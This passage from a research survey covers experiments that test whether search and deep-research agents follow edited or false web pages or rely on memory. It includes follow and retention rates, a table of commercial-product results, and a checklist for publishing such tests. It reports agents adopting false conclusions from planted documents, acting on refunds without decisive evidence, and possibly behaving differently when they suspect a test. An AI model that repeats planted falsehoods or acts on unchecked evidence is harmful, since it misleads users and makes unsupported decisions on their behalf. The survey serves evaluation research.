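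Yang and colleagues found much more replacement, with models giving up a correct answer for a plausible false one in more than half of cases. The documents may explain the difference. Rousseau and colleagues asked for severe factual errors, and their human checkers found some of these easy to recognise. Value substitution would have made the false documents agree with each other, but theirs didn't have to, so an agent that searched twice might see two different false answers. The 33.8% is therefore not a retention rate, and part of it may be luck, since some HotpotQA questions offer only two options.

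The systems also failed in very different ways. Over both sets of questions, Search-R1 answered wrongly in 89.5% of runs with false documents. GPT-5-mini at high effort did so in only 8.2%, mostly because it was still searching when it reached its limit in 63.5% of runs. At low effort, it declined to answer in 45%. Counting only wrong answers would make GPT-5-mini at high effort look very robust, although it was correct in just 24.2% of runs.

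Search-R1's accuracy barely changed with the source of a document. It was 80% when the source was credible and 79% when the content was true but the source was on a list of misleading and fake websites. GPT-5-mini at high effort fell from 63% to 33%, again mainly because it kept searching. Ignoring the source did no harm here because the facts were correct, but it would be harmful if disreputable sites also had the facts wrong.

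### When the supporting pages are gone

To test whether agents could answer from memory, *LiveBrowseComp* removed every document labelled as evidence or as containing the answer from the BrowseComp-Plus collection. The agents could still search, but they found only distractors. The paper compared the results with a closed-book check of the same models. The table gives the share of questions that each model answered correctly in at least one of four attempts.

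| Model | No tools | Search without the supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

All six models did worse with this kind of search than with no search. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents guess an answer from memory and then search for confirmation, and that they search without direction when they can't find any. It calls this "intrinsic knowledge dependence".

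The fall in the table's scores shows only that agents often gave up a remembered answer or never produced it, because an agent that repeated what it remembered would have scored about as well with search as without. The distractors may have persuaded agents of a different answer, or agents may have declined to answer because they found no support, which is scored as an error. *LiveBrowseComp* argues that a robust agent should keep a plausible answer when its search finds nothing useful. But a user who asked for a sourced report might prefer an agent that admits it found no source.

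The stronger evidence for guessing comes from the agents' queries. For each query, the researchers checked where its key information first appeared. In every model they examined, more than half of the queries contained information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result. The share rose above 60% in later rounds. Some of this information may still have depended on the pages, since a model can combine two retrieved facts to infer a name that neither page mentions.

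The researchers also counted how often agents used supporting evidence once they had retrieved it. The rates were low:

- DeepSeek v3.2: 32.2%
- Kimi-K2.5: 31.5%
- MiniMax M2.5: 30.8%
- GLM-5.1: 24.7%

Evidence counted as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. This measure misses evidence that influenced the model without being mentioned, or that the model came back to only later. A mention also doesn't prove that the evidence affected the answer.

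The closed-book scores in *LiveBrowseComp* are higher than those of Rousseau and colleagues, whose systems could answer almost no BrowseComp-Plus questions from memory. Rousseau and colleagues tested much smaller models, and the models in *LiveBrowseComp* had four attempts at each question, which may explain the difference. Leaked answers may also have contributed. Whatever the cause, each model needs its own closed-book check.

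*LiveBrowseComp* introduces a benchmark that tries to prevent agents from answering from memory. Its 335 questions depend on obscure facts published within the 90 days before it was built. Eleven models all scored below 2% without search. With search, they scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, which is 14 to 36 points below their scores on the older BrowseComp questions. People solved about the same share of both sets (31% and 30%), so the new questions are probably not much harder in themselves. The lower scores suggest that memory contributed a good deal to the older results. But questions about recent facts, like those about invented ones, can't test whether an agent would trust its memory over a page.

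### Commercial deep research products

Zhu and colleagues also tested one commercial product, Gemini Deep Research. They couldn't insert anything into its web search, so they supplied the false documents through its interface for local sources and left the web search on. They used the same tasks as for the open-source agents.

| Documents supplied | Reports that endorsed the false conclusion |
|---|---|
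| One paper, high standing | 27% |
| Three papers, high standing | 54% |
| Three papers, medium standing | 46% |
| Three papers, low standing | 8% |
| Three social posts, high standing | 28% |

With four or five papers from institutions of high standing, the rate stayed between 50% and 56%. Each percentage is based on about 100 reports, so its standard error is at most about 5 points. The increase from one document to three and the drop for sources of low standing are both too large to be chance. Gemini Deep Research seems to have been more sensitive to the number and standing of the documents than the open-source agents, which endorsed the false conclusion in 54.7% of reports with a single document and in 46.2% with documents of low standing.

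These comparisons are rough because the documents were delivered differently. Giving more weight to a user's own files may have raised the rate, while evidence from the product's own search may have lowered it. The 0% control comes from the open-source agents, but Gemini Deep Research probably would not have reached such specific false conclusions without the documents.

Zhang and colleagues, at Cornell Tech, found that altered text on user-generated pages can make its way into the reports of research agents.

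None of these studies ran a value-substitution test on a commercial deep research product. The closest experiments used other commercial systems. Yang and colleagues rewrote the search results of models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Zhang and Li altered the data files that Claude Code analysed. The Gemini result shows that a finished product can adopt a false conclusion from a document its user supplies, but it includes no follow rate or retention rate.

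## What a result does and does not show

Suppose an agent reads edited pages and writes that the Humber Bridge opened in 1977. Abbas and colleagues would count this as a good result in their experiment because the year came from the pages the agent cites, but Zhu and colleagues would count it as a failure because the report repeats a falsehood. A follow rate of 76% can therefore mean that an agent is well grounded in its sources or that it is gullible.

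According to *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of geographic questions, a faithful model shouldn't override the supplied information with its memory, and it shouldn't accept false claims from that information or from the user. These demands conflict in a substitution test because the supplied information is false. Only an answer that flags the mismatch between the supplied information and the model's memory comes close to meeting both.

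In *When Context Misleads*, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) made the right answer depend on the user's instruction. They gave five models the same questions and passages under two instructions. One told the model to answer strictly from the passages. The other warned that the passages might be misleading and asked for the factually correct answer. In one dataset, the passages contain a substitute for the original answer, as in value substitution. The substitute is right under the first instruction and wrong under the second.

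The method compares a model's predictions with and without the passages and shifts the answer towards one or the other. Its starting probability of trusting the passages is 0.9 under the strict instruction and 0.3 under the other. On datasets with false passages, it raised the models' accuracy by up to 65.4 percentage points, so the models had often followed a false passage even when they could produce the true answer. Most users of a research agent give neither instruction and want a report that is both true and based on sources.

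### Adding pages that correct the model

A paired design can show whether an agent that follows pages also judges them. The experimenter runs a closed-book check and sorts the facts into two groups. Where the model knew the truth, the pages get a false value. Where it was wrong or had no answer, the pages keep the true value. An agent can then respond in four ways:

| False page, model knew the truth | True page, model was wrong or ignorant | What this suggests |
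|---|---|---|
| Follows the page | Follows the page | The agent uses its pages but judges them poorly |
| Keeps the truth | Follows the page | It uses its pages and can recognise some errors |
| Keeps the truth | Doesn't follow the page | It relies on memory whatever the pages contain |
| Follows the page | Doesn't follow the page | Something is probably wrong with the test, such as a leak or badly matched values |

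Real agents mix these responses, so the useful figure is the gap between how often an agent accepts true values and how often it adopts false ones. Suppose two agents each adopt 60% of the false values. If one accepts 95% of the true values and the other 60%, the first has a gap of 35 points and the second has none. The second agent's rejection of some false values doesn't show good judgement, because it rejects true values just as often. In *ClashEval*, the gap was about 30 points for GPT-4o and about 60 for Claude Opus.

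The gap can mislead if the two groups of facts differ in other ways. A model is usually less sure of the facts it gets wrong, so it may accept corrections readily even if it judges pages poorly. The experimenter should match the groups on the model's confidence in its closed-book answer and on the distance between that answer and the page's value. Facts for which the model had no answer should be counted separately, because the model can accept the page's value without abandoning an earlier answer.

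Conflict flags need the same comparison. An agent that objects to 30% of false values and 30% of true ones isn't detecting errors.

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a good set of controls for such a test. It compares a false passage with a true one in the same style, a false one written for another question, a true but irrelevant one from Wikipedia, and filler text of similar length. The true passage in the same style isolates the effect of the falsehood, while the others show how much adding any text changes the answers.

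### How an agent can rely on memory and believe false pages

*LiveBrowseComp* concluded that agents guess answers from memory, while in *DRNoise* they gave up correct answers because of a single false page. Both can be true of the same agent. It may write the opening year of the Humber Bridge into its plan before searching, and later copy a false year for a footbridge that it has never come across. At least four factors affect which source prevails, and researchers have tested each of them somewhere:

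| Factor | Tests with fixed passages | Tests with agents that search |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model knows the fact | Abbas and colleagues | Yang and colleagues, for short answers |
| How plausible the false value is | Abbas and colleagues | Yang and colleagues, for short answers |
| How many pages agree | *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* | Zhu and colleagues, with added pages |
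| When the page arrives | None | Zhu and colleagues, in two open-source agents |

The number of agreeing pages may also affect how confident an answer sounds. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) first tested which questions GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 could answer unaided, then gave them sets of passages in which none, some or all were false. Both models became more overconfident as the share of false passages rose.

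When false documents arrive can change which agent looks more robust. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, WebThinker endorsed the false conclusion in 27.7% of reports and DeerFlow in 53.3% when the documents arrived at the start. When they arrived just before the writing stage, the rates were 87.7% and 83.3%. WebThinker lost its advantage when no research remained to displace the false material. The documents' position in the search results made little difference, with an average rate of 66.2% at the top and 64.5% at the bottom.

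None of these studies varied all four factors together in one research agent. Their results don't show, for example, whether five agreeing pages would overcome a well-known fact as easily as one late page would.

### When the agent reads the page and rejects it

Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that a model might use a passage and still resist an edit to it. The retention rate counts these cases together with cases where the agent never considered the page's value.

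An agent may read an edited page and reject the edit because other evidence contradicts it. This is a serious objection to treating the retention rate as a measure of how often an agent ignores its sources. The objection is weaker when edits are small and believable, and the agent's notes can sometimes settle individual cases. For example, if an edit changes 1981 to 1977, and the notes include 1977 with a remark that other evidence points to 1981, the agent clearly read the page.

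With an open model, the experimenter can also look for influence that doesn't change the answer. *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally* swapped values behind 418 cited answers and found that only 1.5% of the citations were to passages that fell below the threshold for influence. That figure isn't comparable with a retention rate, because a page can make the edited value more likely while the model still answers from memory.

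### When the page and memory agree

Before the edit, the page and the model's memory usually give the same value, and either might have been enough to produce the claim. In Abbas and colleagues' experiment, the models could also produce the original value without any passages for 10% to 60% of the claims that followed the edited passages, depending on the model. The edit shows which source prevails when the two disagree, but not that the model would have left out the claim without the page.

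Deleting the value from every page directly tests whether the agent needs the pages to answer. If it writes the edited value, 1977, after the edit and the original value, 1981, after the deletion, it follows the pages when they give a value but can answer without them. The edit result matters more to readers worried about outdated facts, because it suggests that the agent would also pick up a real change. The deletion result is more useful for judging whether the search added anything.

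A conflict may also make the model pay more attention to the page than it otherwise would. An unfamiliar date could stand out and affect what the model writes when a familiar one might not. The test can't rule this out because it works by creating a conflict.

### When the edit changes the search

*DRNoise* points out that adding a page can change the order of the search results, the extracts shown, the agent's later queries and when it stops. Editing a value can also redirect the search, so some differences between the two reports may arise even if the agent treated every page it read the same way.

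A test of how a false page changes the finished report should include the page's effects on the agent's search. To study only how the agent writes from its evidence, the experimenter should replay the run from a fixed history or supply all the pages at once. Running both versions gives a rough idea of how much of the effect comes from the search.

### When the model suspects a test

An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave differently from usual. It might reject a page it would normally trust, or follow the page because it assumes the experimenter wants it to. The direction of the error is therefore hard to predict.

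Abbas and colleagues say their largest model detected the manipulation, but its answers show only that it treated the dates as wrong. People do the same with ordinary misprints without suspecting an experiment. Other details could reveal a test more directly, such as the ".example" addresses in the artificial web that Liu and colleagues built, or the old file name that let one of Zhang and Li's agents detect a swap.

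If mentions of a test appear in the agent's reasoning equally often in edited and sham runs, the setup is probably the cause. If they appear only after an edit, the false value is the more likely cause. This comparison can miss suspicion that doesn't appear in the written reasoning.

### What one value leaves out

A result for the opening year says little about the rest of the sentence, let alone the report. Testing more facts helps, but the sample has to be fairly large to rule out a moderate problem. If an agent follows the edit for all of *n* randomly chosen facts, the highest retention rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

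1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 facts, the limit is about 9.5%. The formula treats the facts as independent, so the true limit is higher if several come from the same report. The limit also applies only to the kinds of fact the experimenter sampled, which in most tests are numbers and names.

A model's memory can affect a report even when the model doesn't repeat a remembered value. *MemoReason* (2026) tested models on documents with familiar names and on fictitious versions of those documents. The models did worse on the fictitious versions. But of OLMo-3 7B-Think's 994 wrong answers to reasoning questions about fictitious documents, only 1.0% matched the answer from the original document. Familiarity seems to have helped the models reason, and a retention rate, which counts only repeated values, would miss most of that effect.

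A page can also influence an answer without being cited. In *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, passages that supplied the link between two facts influenced the answer in 76% of cases, but the model cited them in only 30%. A test that edits only cited pages would miss many of these influences.

Finally, an agent could have a high follow rate and still misuse the values it takes from pages. *Lazy Grounding* found that search agents sometimes take the answer from an accurate page about a slightly different question. For instance, an agent asked when a bridge opened might give the year construction began. Telling agents to check every condition in the question reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them.

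### Asking the model for its source

Asking the agent where it got the year would be much easier than editing pages. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) examined how four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, answer such a question. Each model was given a one-sentence document and a factual question. When the document stated that the capital of France is Tokyo, the models answered "Tokyo", as instructed, and attributed the answer to the document. When the document was a sentence about snow, they answered "Paris" and attributed the answer to their own knowledge.

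The researchers then changed the document after the model had answered but before they asked about the source. A language model stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache and uses them when it processes later text. The researchers deleted the document's stored results or replaced them with another document's, and left the results for the question and answer unchanged.

None of the models changed its account of its source, although they could all quote the replacement document when asked. In the reverse test, a model that had answered "Paris" from memory also didn't start crediting the document when the researchers replaced it with a sentence naming Paris. In a repeat with Wikipedia paragraphs, models that had credited a false document still did so in 98.4% to 100% of cases after the researchers deleted or replaced it.

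In another experiment, Afendulev and colleagues left the document alone and replaced the stored results for the question and answer with those from a run that had the same question and answer but a different source. The models' accounts matched that run in every case with the simple facts, and in 97.2% to 100% of cases with the Wikipedia paragraphs. The accounts therefore depended on something that remained from answering, and not just on rereading the document to see whether it agreed with the answer, as a model that post-rationalises its citations might do.

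This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the accounts are accurate. The researchers kept only runs in which both the model's answer and its account were as expected, which was 92% to 100% of runs in most conditions. They also can't tell whether the stored results record that the model used a document or only that a relevant one was available. When the document correctly named Paris, the expected account was "the document", although the model could have answered from memory. A model that credits any relevant document would pass this test, but it would be wrong whenever a citation is supported but unfaithful.

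A research agent is also a harder case than the models in this experiment, which answered one short question and were then asked one fixed question about the source. In an agent built from several models, the model that writes the report may have only another model's notes. It would then lack the stored results from reading the page, and would probably have to infer the source from the notes.

An experimenter can check what an agent says about its sources by asking, after the edited run, where it got each tested fact. If the report still gives the original date of 1981, but the agent credits the history site where that date was changed, the agent is wrong about its source. Enough of these comparisons would show how far to trust what the agent says about its sources when nobody has edited the pages.

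### Evidence in the log and reliance in the model

An experimenter can also check the log to see whether the agent had the right evidence before it wrote a claim. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that take actions, such as issuing refunds, in a benchmark of 656 cases. Before refunding a charge, the agent has to establish that this particular charge is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund. Looking up another charge for the same amount doesn't count. A program checks the log for the required evidence.

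Such a check establishes observable support. The log shows what information the agent had and what it did. Lin and colleagues stress that the log can't show what the model relied on internally.

The researchers altered the evidence in 43 cases for three agents, based on DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen models. When one decisive record was unavailable, the agents acted less often but still acted in 66 of 129 runs. In 65 of those 66, the agent had called the tool that should have supplied the record, though not necessarily before acting. A reader who saw only the list of tool calls might think the agent had checked properly.

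In 22 of the cases, the researchers also changed a record so that it ruled out the action. This lowered the share of runs in which the agent acted by 54.5 to 70.0 percentage points, while removing the record lowered it by 37.2 to 45.2 points. The two ranges cover different sets of cases, but they suggest that agents overlook missing evidence more easily than contrary evidence. Changing a page may therefore show that an agent depends on it even when deleting the page would not.

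These experiments still measure behaviour, which agents can change for other reasons. In another condition, the record remained unavailable, but the requester claimed that someone had already checked it and found it satisfactory. The agents then acted in only 22 of 129 runs. The claim should have made the action look safer, so the agents may have found it suspicious. Seeing how an agent responds to an edit provides stronger evidence than a log, but it doesn't show why the agent responded that way.

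### What a published test should disclose

A reader needs at least the following to judge a published follow rate or retention rate:

1. **The system and its instructions.** This includes the model version, the agent program, the dates of the runs, and whether the prompt told the agent to use only its sources or to look for errors.
2. **The choice of facts.** The study should describe how the experimenters selected the facts, which claims they could not test, and the closed-book results, with separate rates for facts the model knew and facts it didn't.
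3. **The edited values.** Readers need the list of original and edited values, the size of the changes, and the method used to check that they were believable. If the study included true pages that corrected the model, it should report those results alongside the others.
4. **The delivery.** The study should say which pages, titles and search extracts it changed, when the agent received them, and how often the original value leaked through. The form of the message belongs here too. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), a set of experiments with Claude Opus 5, keeps a false claim the same and varies the kind of message that contains it.
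5. **Every outcome.** Counts of followed, retained, flagged, omitted and other values let readers recalculate the rates with a different denominator.
6. **Chance variation.** The study should give the number of runs per fact, the results of the sham runs, and intervals that allow for several facts coming from one report.
7. **The scoring.** Readers need the rules for vague or derived claims and the judge's agreement with people, broken down by outcome.
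8. **Examples.** A few edited pages with the resulting reports, including failures and doubtful cases, let readers check whether they would have believed the edit and given the same label.
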